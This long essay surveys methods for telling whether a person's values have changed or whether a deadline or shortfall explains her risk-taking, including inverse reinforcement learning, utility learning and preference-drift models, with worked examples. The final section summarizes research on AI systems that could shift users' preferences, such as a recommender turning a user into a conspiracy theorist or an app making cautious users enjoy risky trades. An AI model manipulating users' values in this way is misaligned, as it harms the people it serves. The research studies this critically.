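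Multiplying Bayes factors assumes that each choice is an independent test. If a player has misunderstood the rules, she may make the same mistake ten times, and her ten choices then provide little more evidence than one. Using several different interventions reduces this problem.

### Choosing the next question

With only two explanations and a simple game, an observer can find a choice that tells them apart by reading a table of best moves. This is much harder with dozens of explanations. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts to design an economic game for which competing models would make predictions as different as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than one a computer found.

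To choose a question, Cheng and colleagues take each pair of candidates and calculate how much each would lose, by its own standards, if it made the other's best choice. They multiply the two losses and look for the question with the largest product. In the target game's original position, both candidates prefer to gamble, so the product is zero. A prize-seeker who gambled would lose 0.25 of her chance of the prize if given an extra round and 0.5 if given a free point. If the risk-lover would lose equally by playing safe in both cases, the free point gives twice the product.

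In a test on simulated people, a program had to identify the right one of 36 candidate attitudes to risk by choosing from 500 possible questions. It took up to 5,000 rounds when it chose questions at random, and far fewer when it used the rule. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the program would probably need more questions with real people.

When the true attitude was not on the list, the program that followed the rule eventually settled on the closest candidate. This could be serious here, because the attitudes that Cheng and colleagues use range only from risk-averse to risk-neutral, so someone who had come to love gambling would appear risk-neutral. A designer who used the method on people near deadlines would have to add risk-prone candidates, and candidates with fixed values and different targets.

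A question can be uninformative because its answer is obvious. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who treats a patient if the chance of a heart attack is above some threshold. Her threshold reflects how bad she thinks a needless treatment is compared with a missed heart attack. If tests always settled the diagnosis, doctors with different thresholds would make identical decisions, and observing more cases would not show how any of them weighed the two errors.

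When the diagnosis is uncertain, an observer who knows each patient's chance of a heart attack can estimate the threshold. To get within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs about

ln(2/δ) / (*p*ε)

decisions, where *p* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' chances range evenly from 0 to 1, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

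Close calls are best for measuring how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. But for deciding between two explanations, the best question has an obvious answer under each, provided the two answers are opposite. This is the reason to use a free point, which makes the best choice obvious to anyone who wants only the prize.

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looks for informative driving situations. The program keeps a set of attitudes to risk that a driver might have, and each observed action can rule some out. Many actions rule out nothing new, so the program favours situations likely to produce a reaction unlike those it has already learned from. In simpler simulations that did not involve driving, where artificial experts controlled six randomly generated systems, it learned faster and more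 consistently than a program that did not choose its situations.

The evidence from people is weaker. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that sped up, slowed down or held its speed every four seconds. For one participant, the most informative moment came when he kept driving fast while closing in on the car ahead. Chen and colleagues checked afterwards that their method would have favoured the kind of situation that proved informative, but they did not compare it with choosing situations at random for people. Their model also describes attitudes to risk through the probabilities that a driver acts on, which would make it hard to tell a driver who accepts danger from one who thinks the car ahead won't brake.

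### When clever questions speed up a mistake

Researchers often choose questions by their expected information gain, which measures how much the answer should change the observer's probabilities on average. Starting from even odds, one bit would settle the matter. A choice after a free point is expected to provide 0.53 bits if players are 90 percent reliable and 0.12 bits if they are 70 percent reliable, while a choice in the original position provides none. *Active Inference with People* (2026) also accounts for the resources each question requires, so a question that is easier to ask can come before a more informative one. This supports asking Ruth about sums of money before offering her an extra week.

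The calculation can mislead if the observer's assumptions are wrong. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated experiments in which a computer chose each question based on earlier answers but started with wrong assumptions about the participants. The computer still did better than a fixed list of questions at measuring a trait. But when the aim was to choose between models, wrong assumptions could favour the wrong model, and choosing questions this way could make the bias worse.

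Suppose an observer expects people with fixed values to play safe 90 percent of the time in some test, and people who like risk to play safe 30 percent of the time. A hurried player with fixed values plays safe 60 percent of the time. Each safe choice triples the odds that her values are fixed, and each gamble divides them by seven. If the observer starts at even odds, six safe choices and four gambles bring the odds to about 3.3 to 1 in favour of changed values. After a hundred choices in the same proportion, the odds are about 150,000 to 1, even though her values are fixed. The observer could have avoided this error by first using the original position to measure how noisy her choices were.

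As another precaution, the program in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) observes an expert in each available environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, and only then concentrates on the environments where it has most left to learn. In their experiments, it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods did. Their guarantees assume that the expert has the same rewards in every environment, so the method could not by itself detect a change of values partway through.

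### Disbelief and private targets

Ruth may not believe that her deadline has moved. If she suspects that head office will count only sales made by the original date, she should keep pursuing the long shot, and an observer may wrongly conclude that she has come to like risk. Such suspicion is a practical problem, as participants in Deditius-Island's pilot doubted that they would be paid for their points.

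If some players don't believe in the extra round, continued gambling is much weaker evidence of changed values than a switch to safety is of fixed values. Suppose half of all players with fixed values don't believe in the round and go on gambling 90 percent of the time. The chance that a player with fixed values plays safe then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A safe choice still multiplies the odds on fixed values by 5, but a gamble multiplies the odds on changed values by only 1.8, instead of 9. A free point already on the scoreboard should be easier to believe in than a promised round, and experience helps too. Chen and colleagues gave their drivers 40 practice stages to form expectations about the other car.

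A private target can have a similar effect. Suppose the player who is 2 points short has bet a friend that she will finish at least 1 point above the official target, and the bet is worth more to her than the prize. After one free point, playing safe wins the prize but loses the bet, while gambling gives her an even chance of winning both. She should gamble, even though her values haven't changed. After a second free point, she has won the prize and needs 1 more point for the bet, so she should play safe, whereas a risk-lover would still gamble. If someone keeps gambling after a small concession, the observer can therefore try a larger one before deciding that her values have changed.

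### Hypothetical answers and the effects of asking

Asking people what they would choose is the easiest intervention, but they may not do what they say. Laidlaw and Russell warn that abstract comparisons can be hard to evaluate and give biased results, partly because people respond differently to odds they read about and those they have experienced. Ruth may also give the answer she thinks a sensible salesperson should give. If the observer asks the same question early and late in the quarter, a constant bias will largely cancel out, but one that grows as the deadline approaches will not. The bias might grow because an employee who is behind may be especially keen to sound prudent.

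Questions can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) prefer designs fixed in advance, partly because participants may notice an experiment adapting to them and behave differently. Participants in the driving study tended to change their style between runs to "do better", which kept Chen and colleagues from repeating the experiment under different conditions. Someone who answers fifty questions about gambles may likewise get better at calculating odds, or bored enough to take risks for fun. Repeating the first question at the end can show that a person's choices have shifted, but not why.

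Concessions create a further problem if people learn to expect them. Suppose Ruth's firm extends her deadline whenever she pursues a long shot in the last week. She then has a reason to pursue long shots even when a renewal would earn her the bonus, because they get her more time. The test has given her this reason without changing her values. The firm can avoid this by deciding at random who gets an extension, whatever deals they are pursuing.

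## Choosing and fitting a model

An observer who has seen Ruth choose under several targets and deadlines still needs a model to draw conclusions about her values. Every model holds some things about her constant and lets others vary, and it can only show changes in the things it lets vary. Published methods fall into three families: those that hold her attitude to risk constant, those that hold her utility function for her final total constant, and those that let her rewards change over time. A designer should ask what each method would find if Ruth's values were fixed but the record left out how far she was from her quota.

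### A constant attitude to risk

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people care only about the average of their total reward. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning drops this assumption. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues presented an early version in 2017, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it. In the extended model, a person judges each option by a coherent risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfies four conditions. One such measure is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 90 percent. A person who averages over all cases is risk-neutral, and the fewer cases she includes, the more cautious she is.

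Suppose Ruth judges her two deals by their average sales in the worst 90 percent of cases. The renewal brings $30,000. The new client brings nothing 75 percent of the time, so the worst 90 percent of cases include all of these failures and only some of the successes, and average sales across them are $20,000. By this measure, she should take the renewal, and the same is true for any share below 100 percent.

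Her sales so far can't change this, because one of the four conditions is translation invariance:

ρ(*Z* + *a*) = ρ(*Z*) + *a*.

Here *Z* is an uncertain cost, ρ(*Z*) is its measured risk and *a* is a fixed amount. Adding the $940,000 she has already sold shifts both deals equally, so their order stays the same. Singh and colleagues' range of attitudes also stops at risk-neutral, so it cannot describe someone who prefers the more variable deal.

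Singh and colleagues tested their model on ten people in a driving simulator, who followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. With about a minute of data from each driver, the model predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. But the drivers had no total to reach by a deadline, so the task could not expose this weakness.

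Coherent risk measures can also describe someone who distrusts the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No utility function for the prize explains this. Ruth's one in four chance of signing the new client is only her estimate. She might avoid such clients because she distrusts her estimates, even if she doesn't mind variability. If we fit a model in which she trusts them, we would mistake her distrust for risk aversion.

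Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, allow for people who like risk. They apply prospect theory's value curve to the surprise at each step, which is the difference between how well a choice turned out and how well the person expected it to. In a simple version, the person multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, so they are risk-averse if κ is positive and risk-seeking if it is negative. An option's value is the expectation at which these weighted surprises average to zero.

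This model is also translation-invariant, and the person's choices depend only on her current state. But the designer can define the state to include the points still needed and the rounds left, and make the prize the only reward. In the target game, a player who is 2 points short in the last round wins half the time if she gambles. If the prize is worth 1, the value *q* of gambling satisfies (1 − κ)(1 − *q*) = (1 + κ)*q*, so *q* = (1 − κ)/2. The table gives the values for three players.

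| 2 points short | Risk-averse (κ = 0.5) | Risk-neutral (κ = 0) | Risk-prone (κ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round left, gamble | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One round left, play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds left, gamble first | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Two rounds left, play safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three players should play safe with two rounds left and gamble with one left. So a player whose attitude to risk stays constant can still suddenly start gambling near a deadline, given the right state and rewards.

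If the state leaves out the shortfall, a model of this kind fitted to Ruth's whole record will give an average attitude to risk that is wrong in most weeks, but it won't show a change. If a designer instead fits the model separately to the first eleven weeks and to the last one, the two fits will give different attitudes to risk, and the designer could easily mistake the difference for a change in Ruth's values.

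### A fixed utility for the total

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate what a person is collecting from how she feels about ending up with more or less of it. They assume that she chooses the plan that maximizes

E[*U*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H)],

where *r*₁ to *r*_H are the rewards at each of *H* steps and *U* is an increasing utility function. The curve applies to the total, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning simply averages the total.

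This makes past gains relevant. In one of their examples, a person can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already collected €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have collected nothing. The options are the same in both cases, but the resulting totals fall on different parts of the curve. Past gains don't matter if *U* is a straight line, because its slope is the same everywhere. They also don't matter if no option involves chance, because the person then picks the largest total.

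To find the best plan, Lazzati and Metelli use an established method that adds the reward collected so far, *y*, to the state. They set every reward before the last step to zero and replace the last reward, *r*, with *U*(*y* + *r*), the utility of the final total. Backward induction can then solve the problem as an ordinary decision problem. With points as the rewards and a *U* that jumps at the target, this procedure gives the same best moves as the earlier table for the target game. Their *U* has to be continuous and always rising, but a very steep slope closely approximates a jump. They also construct a problem in which no single step can give a reward above 1, and the best plan that ignores the running total has an expected utility 0.5 lower than the best plan overall.

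The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round the totals to a grid. This is easy in Ruth's case. If her firm rounds sales to the nearest $10,000 and the total is at most $1,200,000, a 13-week quarter has about 1,600 combinations of sales and week.

### Why one situation does not fix the curve

Suppose the observer knows only that Ruth pursued the new client when she had sold $940,000. At least two utility curves explain her choice. Her utility might jump at $1,000,000, where she earns the bonus, or it might grow with the square of her sales above $940,000. On the second curve, the renewal is worth 30² = 900 (counting sales in thousands), and the client is worth 0.25 × 120² = 3,600.

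The two curves imply different choices once she has sold $980,000. Under the curve with the jump, she should take the renewal. Under the squared curve, the renewal is worth 70² = 4,900 and pursuing the client is worth 0.25 × 160² + 0.75 × 40² = 7,600, so she should still pursue the client. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly and yet have no best plan in common once the odds or the rewards change.

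More encouragingly, they also prove that only one utility function would fit if the observer knew every best plan for every possible set of odds and rewards (given at least three states, two actions and two steps). An older technique, the standard gamble, makes this plausible. The observer offers a person either a sure total or a gamble between the best total and the worst one, and varies the odds until the person finds both equally good. If the best total has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, the chance of winning at that point is the utility of the sure total. Repeating this for every total would trace the whole utility curve.

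Nobody can observe every possible environment, so in practice the theorem is a reason to collect choices made under different targets and deadlines, since each new one can rule out some of the remaining curves.

Lazzati and Metelli provide two programs for working with the curves that remain. One, CATY-UL, tests a curve that the observer proposes. For each environment, it estimates how far the expected utility of the person's behaviour under that curve falls short of the best plan's. It accepts the curve if these shortfalls add up to less than a chosen tolerance.

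For example, suppose one player in the target game wants only the prize and another gambles every time. Both start 2 points short, once with one round left and once with two. The table gives the share of the best possible expected utility that each player loses under two proposed curves.

| Player and game | Utility jumps at 2 points | Utility is the square of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize, one round | 0% | 0% |
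| Wants the prize, two rounds | 0% | 33% |
| Always gambles, one round | 0% | 0% |
| Always gambles, two rounds | 25% | 0% |

The one-round game can't separate the curves, because both players gamble in it. The two-round game matches each player to the right one.

The other program, TRACTOR-UL, finds a curve by itself. It starts from any curve, works out the best plan for it, and compares how often that plan would reach each total with how often the person did. If the plan reaches a total more often than the person did, the program lowers that total's utility, and if less often, the program raises it. It then adjusts the curve so that the curve never falls and never rises too steeply, and repeats these steps.

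The limit on steepness matters for anyone with a quota, because a bonus makes utility rise very sharply at the quota. If the limit is too low, the program will fit a gentle curve there and miss the reason for the gambling. But the number of demonstrations that Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee requires grows roughly with the square of the limit.

### Do people take account of what they have already earned?

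Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory how they would play a five-step game with four levels. At most levels, a player could earn a set amount for certain, earn twice as much but risk a one in five chance of dropping a level, or earn nothing for a one in three chance of moving up. The questions covered 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far. Ten of the 15 people sometimes changed their action when only the money earned so far was different.

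This is modest evidence that models should include the running total. The payments were imaginary, and listing the money earned so far may have led participants to think it should matter. Someone who answered carelessly could also appear to have taken it into account. The game had no target, so the study provides little evidence about shortfalls.

The researchers then compared four utility functions by how much expected utility the participants' choices would have lost under each. The average loss was 28 percent for a straight line, 45 percent for a square and 13 percent for a square root. They had also measured each person's own curve with eight standard gambles, but the average loss under those curves was 22 percent, so using the same square root for everybody did better.

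Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry their attitude to a single gamble over to a five-step problem, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Either way, the result is a reason not to rely on Ruth's answers about sums of money to predict how she will work through a quarter. Two participants lost at most 1 percent under all four curves, so their choices gave almost no evidence about which curve was right.

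The method takes the rewards as known and learns only the curve. Lazzati and Metelli call learning both together the most interesting and challenging problem, and leave it for later work. A designer must therefore decide in advance what Ruth is accumulating. If it is sales, her quota will appear as a steep rise in the curve at $1,000,000. If she also enjoys pursuing new clients, the program can represent that enjoyment only through the curve.

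The steep rise in a curve over sales also moves when the quota changes, for example to $1,200,000 next quarter. A program fitted to each quarter separately would then produce two different utility functions, even though Ruth wants the bonus exactly as much as before. Measuring her total relative to the quota avoids this. Methods in this family track what a person has, but a designer can still mistake a new requirement for new values if the model leaves out what she needs.

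### Rewards that change over time

The remaining family of models allows values to change. Much of this work comes from neuroscientists who study animals moving freely for hours. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow, 2022) models an animal's reward as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every place. A mouse might have one map with a high value at the water and another with a high value at home. The weights on the maps drift smoothly, so the mouse's preference between water and home can change gradually.

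*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the drift with sudden switches between a small number of reward functions. Zhu and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated traveller that heads for a goal but may turn back. It has a 30 percent chance of turning back each time it hits a barrier, and a 50 percent chance if it is still travelling at the eighth step. The switching model predicted the traveller's behaviour better and also did better on data from mice in a labyrinth. Zhu and colleagues concluded that sudden switches describe such behaviour better than smooth change.

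In the simulation, the traveller's goal switches because the researchers programmed it to. But a traveller with fixed values might also turn back at the eighth step if it no longer had time to arrive. If the model's state includes the traveller's position but not the time left, a change of goal and a lack of time would look much the same. So even if switches fit the data better than drift, it's possible that only the circumstances changed.

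The labyrinth data present a similar problem. Ten thirsty mice explored 127 positions in the dark for seven hours, and could collect water at one of them at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, found three goals in the record, which they identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. But a mouse that has just drunk can't get more water for 90 seconds, so it may do best to leave and come back later, even if it always values water equally. If the model's state includes only the mouse's position, the model can represent this only as a change of goal.

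The researchers call these goals "intentions", which is a better word than "values". They compared their model with single-reward-function models that used only the mouse's position. A fairer comparison would be with a single-reward-function model whose state also includes the time since the last drink, and perhaps the amount drunk.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem of missing circumstances by letting rewards depend on recent history. Its model outperformed models without history, as we would expect if some of the missing circumstances lay in the recent past. The method requires a lot of computation, because keeping just two positions in the state increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129. Adding a shortfall requires much less, because it summarizes a whole quarter of sales in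 one number.

Sheng and colleagues avoid the heavy computation by using a small neural network that takes the whole history as input and estimates which goal is active. They tested it on a simulated traveller with a hidden frustration counter that rises by one at each barrier. The chance of switching goals is 0.15 times the count, up to 0.9, and the counter resets after a switch. The network tracked the hidden count closely, and its goal estimate switched sharply after repeated barriers.

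A network like this could also infer Ruth's shortfall from her sales history. It would then predict very accurately when she would turn to long shots, but represent each turn as a switch of intention. If every quarter in the data has the same quota, the explanation can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate.

Accurate prediction also doesn't establish how many reward functions a person has. Sheng and colleagues tested their model on choices it had not been fitted to, scoring it by log-likelihood, where closer to zero is better. As they raised the number of goals from one to six, the score improved at every step, from −0.87 to −0.52 for the mice and from −2.52 to −0.82 for a robot arm that people were steering. A designer who relied on the score alone would therefore have kept adding supposed values. Sheng and colleagues settled on three goals for the mice and four for the robot arm,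 partly because additional ones were hard to interpret.

### As few changes as possible

Shehab and colleagues take the opposite approach and look for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward function. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each stretch of behaviour for as long as one constant reward function can explain it. When none can, it records a change and starts a new stretch. They prove that this always gives the minimum number of changes, because each stretch reaches back as far as possible.

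The algorithm would still report a false change of values if the data left out the shortfall. Suppose Ruth's record shows only that she could pursue either a renewal or a new client each week. A constant reward function then implies the same chance of pursuing a new client every week. If her actual chance rises from 10 to 90 percent in the last week, the algorithm has to report a switch, even though her values haven't changed.

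If the state in the target game includes the points still needed and the algorithm is given the game's end time, a constant reward for crossing the target reproduces the earlier player's probabilities of 0.31 and 0.90, so the algorithm would no longer report a false switch.

That wouldn't prove that she wants the prize, since other constant rewards might fit too. The algorithm can also miss real changes when data are scarce. Shehab and colleagues tested it on simulated behaviour with five real switches over 50 steps on a grid of 25 squares. It found all five with 8 million recorded journeys, 3.5 on average with 1 million, and about one with 200,000. Ruth produces only four quarters of data a year, so a designer would need much stronger restrictions on her possible rewards to learn anything, and shouldn't take a result of "no switch" as evidence that her values are stable.

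Whether a model needs a change in reward can depend on which variables its state includes. In the researchers' own example, an agent gets thirsty while exploring, and its reward switches to reaching water. If the state included thirst, the model could explain the same behaviour without a switch in reward.

### Drifting preferences in AI systems

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference, a recent method for building changing priorities into AI systems. The agent has several objectives and treats their weights as hidden quantities that drift with context. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it from recent experience and uses it to choose actions. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks where events changed the objectives, it performed better after a change than agents with fixed weights.

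This is evidence that such an agent adapts well, but it doesn't show whether a person's values have changed. If Ruth's shortfall were part of the unrecorded context, a similar method applied to her would produce a higher weight on large deals. A distribution over the weights would represent uncertainty about their size, but not about whether they were her values.

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a system in which an outer network sets priorities and an inner network acts on them. The paper argues that if the outer network's task is long-term survival, it will learn to shift the priorities with the circumstances. Someone who observed only the inner network would see preferences change, even though the system's overall goal had stayed the same.

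Developers of language models face the same question when they train on people's comparisons of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) formalizes what happens when a relevant circumstance is missing from the data. A person's utility depends on both the option and a hidden context, but the learner's data include only the option, so its single ranking must average over the contexts. For Ruth, the hidden context would be the shortfall.

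*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) accounts for drift by giving older comparisons less weight, with one discount parameter setting how quickly the weight shrinks. This is sensible if preferences drift, but it could make predictions worse for someone with recurring deadlines. Suppose each week's choice counts half as much as the next week's. Ruth's one long shot then counts about as much as the eleven weeks of renewals before it combined. On the first day of the new quarter, when she has good reason to go back to renewals, the model would give about equal probability to her wanting either.

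Work on personal assistants has begun to separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls distinguishing stable signals from transient noise the key challenge in tracking a user's preferences, and lists urgency among the circumstances a system should detect. Gao's *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) includes a dataset of 10,000 entries based on conversations that reveal either a stable or a situational preference. Such data could teach a system to look for circumstances. But Ruth's long shots follow from a lasting wish for the bonus, so they are neither noise nor a passing wish. A system that labeled them "situational" would still need to know the quota to predict when she will take them again.

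### A fitting procedure

A designer can combine these methods in four steps. Published work supports each tool, but none of these papers tests the whole sequence on people near deadlines.

The designer should first include the requirement, the resources held, the time left and the available options in the state. The foraging models and Lazzati and Metelli's enlarged state both support this. Recording the shortfall as well as total sales lets one set of values apply to quarters with different quotas. The designer must judge which other circumstances to include, such as rent or a private target, and should do so before looking at the choices people made.

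The next step is to fit fixed values, with rewards only for final outcomes. A reasonable starting point for Ruth would be

*U*(*y*) = *b* × [*y* reaches the quota] + *c* × *y*ᵃ,

where *y* is her final sales and the bracket is 1 if she reaches the quota and 0 if she doesn't. The number *b* measures how much she wants the bonus, *c* how much she cares about sales for their own sake, and *a* the curvature of that concern. The second term allows for her caring about a near miss. The model also needs a number for how noisy her choices are. The literature supports using a utility of the total and restricting it, but this particular formula is only a suggestion. Fitting fixed values before changing ones is also a judgement, in the spirit of Stigler and Becker's advice.

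The designer should only then let something change, preferably one number at a time and as rarely as possible. The more complicated model should be preferred only if it better predicts choices under a target or deadline that neither model was fitted to. Researchers routinely test models on choices they have held back, but if those choices come from the same situations, a model with the wrong explanation can still predict them. Shehab and colleagues used a harder test for a related method, which builds changing rewards from a few shared features. They learned the rewards on an open grid and used them to predict behaviour on grids with barriers or sticky squares, where the method did better than two rivals. Using a new target to decide between fixed and changing values is an inference that extends their idea.

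The target game shows why the new situation should include a new target. Three explanations could account for a player who gambles with probability 0.90 when she is 2 points short in the last round. She may only want the prize, she may have acquired a lasting taste for gambling during the game, or she may have a taste for gambling that appears whenever one round is left. The table shows how likely she is to gamble under each explanation.

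| Situation | Wants the prize | Lasting new taste | Taste for last-round gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points short, one round left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same player gets an extra round | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| The same player gets a free point instead | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The extra-round test can't separate a wish for the prize from a taste for last-round gambles, so a designer who tested only new deadlines could keep the wrong model. The free-point test separates these, but not the two tastes. Using both tests distinguishes all three explanations.

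If the model with changing values predicts better, the designer should compare the times of its switches with the calendar and the recorded circumstances. Switches that come late in each quarter and soon reverse suggest that the state still omits a relevant circumstance. A taste for risk that appears once and persists through different targets is better evidence that values changed. This check is also an inference from how each family of models handles missing information.

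The designer should also report how uncertain the choice between models is. Researchers increasingly look for the whole set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour instead of picking one, and Lazzati and Metelli's test of proposed curves does this for utilities. These sets usually cover only one kind of model. It would be natural to extend them to include both fixed and changing values, but these papers don't do so.

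Suppose the evidence makes it three times as likely that the player wants the prize as that she has acquired a lasting taste for gambling. Her chance of gambling after a free point is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. The designer should report the 0.10 and the 0.90 along with the average, because a reader given only the average would expect about three gambles in her next ten choices, when she will probably make either about one or about nine.

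## Deciding what an assistant should do

An assistant that chooses for someone has to act before it knows whether that person's values have changed, so it needs to know how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose Tom has $10,000 in June and needs $16,000 by the end of the month for the deposit on a flat. He puts everything into a volatile fund that is equally likely to leave him with $16,000 or $4,000. He ends up with $16,000 and pays the deposit. In September he has another $10,000, no particular use for it, and an assistant that invests for him. The assistant has a record of only one choice, the one he made in June.

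The assistant can leave the new money in an account that pays no interest, or put it in the same fund at the same odds. If Tom's utility for money is still its square root, the fund is worth a sure $9,000 to him, so using it costs him the equivalent of $1,000. If he has come to like risk and his utility is now the square of the amount, the fund is worth a sure $11,662, so leaving the money in the account costs him the equivalent of $1,662. The last column of the table is based on odds of three to one that his values have not changed.

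| What the assistant does | Loss if his values are fixed | Loss if he has come to like risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the money in the account | $0 | $1,662 | $416 |
| Puts half in the fund | $230 | $1,222 | $478 |
| Puts it all in the fund | $1,000 | $0 | $750 |

Ignoring a real change is the more expensive mistake here but also the less likely one, so the assistant should leave the money where it is. Splitting the money is best only if the chance of a change is between about 34 and 39 percent, and above that the assistant should use the fund. It could also ask Tom, who could answer in a minute. A question that settled the matter would save him $416 on average.

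Comparing the two losses in dollars means treating a missed thrill as seriously as savings put at risk, which not everyone would do. It also leaves out that Tom can move money out of the account whenever he likes but can't get back $6,000 lost in the fund.

Some trading software already keeps a fixed risk setting when conditions change. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two fleets of agents built on language models. A slider fixed the agents' leverage, or how much they borrowed to enlarge their bets. Volatility varied 5.7-fold, so the same leverage was much riskier at some times than at others. The paper recommends adjusting leverage for volatility, which would keep the level of risk constant.

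### Copying the gamble or serving its purpose

Some machines only need to predict what people will do. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), ten people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. A robot that predicted they would choose the higher average often reached for the cup they wanted. A robot that predicted their choices using a version of prospect theory stayed out of their way, and people finished faster with it.

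Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but someone who prefers a sure 20 points may be getting what she wants. Their robot didn't have to decide whether her choice was a mistake, because it needed the same forecast either way, but a robot building the tower on her behalf would have to. Similarly, both explanations of Tom's behaviour predict that he would choose the fund in June, but what an assistant should do for him in September depends on which explanation is right.

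An assistant that doesn't know what a person's gambles were for must still take some attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model has a systematic default attitude to risk when an instruction leaves a trade-off open. If Tom says nothing about risk, the assistant applies the model's default attitude instead of his.

### Removing the shortfall

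If a shortfall is causing the risk-taking, removing it may help more than finding a good gamble. For example, a household might gamble because it is $100 short of its rent on Friday and doesn't get paid until Monday. An assistant that copies its gambling would look for a bet that could win the $100, and if the bet failed, the household would be further behind. Asking the landlord to wait until Monday would probably work better, even with a $25 late fee, but an assistant that had recorded only that the household likes gambling would have no reason to ask.

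The extra week that helps an observer understand Ruth would also help her. If a second renewal is available, the week raises her chance of the bonus from 0.25 to nearly 1, which is worth almost $15,000 to her on average. But her firm would pay for it, so her assistant can only ask for the extension. The firm might agree, since rigid deadlines can be expensive for it too, as they were for Larkin's software vendor.

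One objection is that the target may not be worth helping someone reach. Ruth may think the quota her manager chose is absurd. Tom may find that he can't afford the flat, and the man at the racetrack may wish the next day that nobody had helped him chase his $100. An assistant that makes every target easier to reach will sometimes help people get things they later regret wanting.

This is a good reason not to treat a target as a person's final aim. Most targets are means to something else, so the assistant can ask what would happen if the person missed this one. If Tom could find an equally good flat in August, he doesn't need $16,000 by the end of June and has no reason to risk $6,000. But the objection doesn't justify ignoring targets that other people impose, such as the rent a household has to pay its landlord. A sensible default is to help with the target, and to question it when missing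 it would do less harm than the gamble might.

### When values really have changed

Suppose Tom convinces the assistant that he now likes risk. The assistant still has to decide whether to act on his current preferences or on the more cautious ones he had when he saved the money. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change and an AI system can affect how it changes. The paper compares eight objectives for the system, which differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions they use to evaluate outcomes, and finds serious flaws in all of them.

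If the system considers only a person's earlier self, it may hold people to values they have outgrown, and it can even make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life.

If an assistant considers only what a person's later self wants, it is free to change the person. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, and she may end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

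A third objective adds up how the person feels at each moment, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximizes clicks over time. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one the system shows him scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. The total is zero over two steps and 100 over three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead has an incentive to change him. The same arithmetic could apply to an investment app that is rewarded for how much users enjoy each trade. The app might learn, without being asked to, to make cautious users enjoy risky trades.

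Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob but not everyone. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait, which pleases a user immediately but later makes her lose trust in the system. The system chooses clickbait if it plans only for the short term and avoids it if it plans further ahead.

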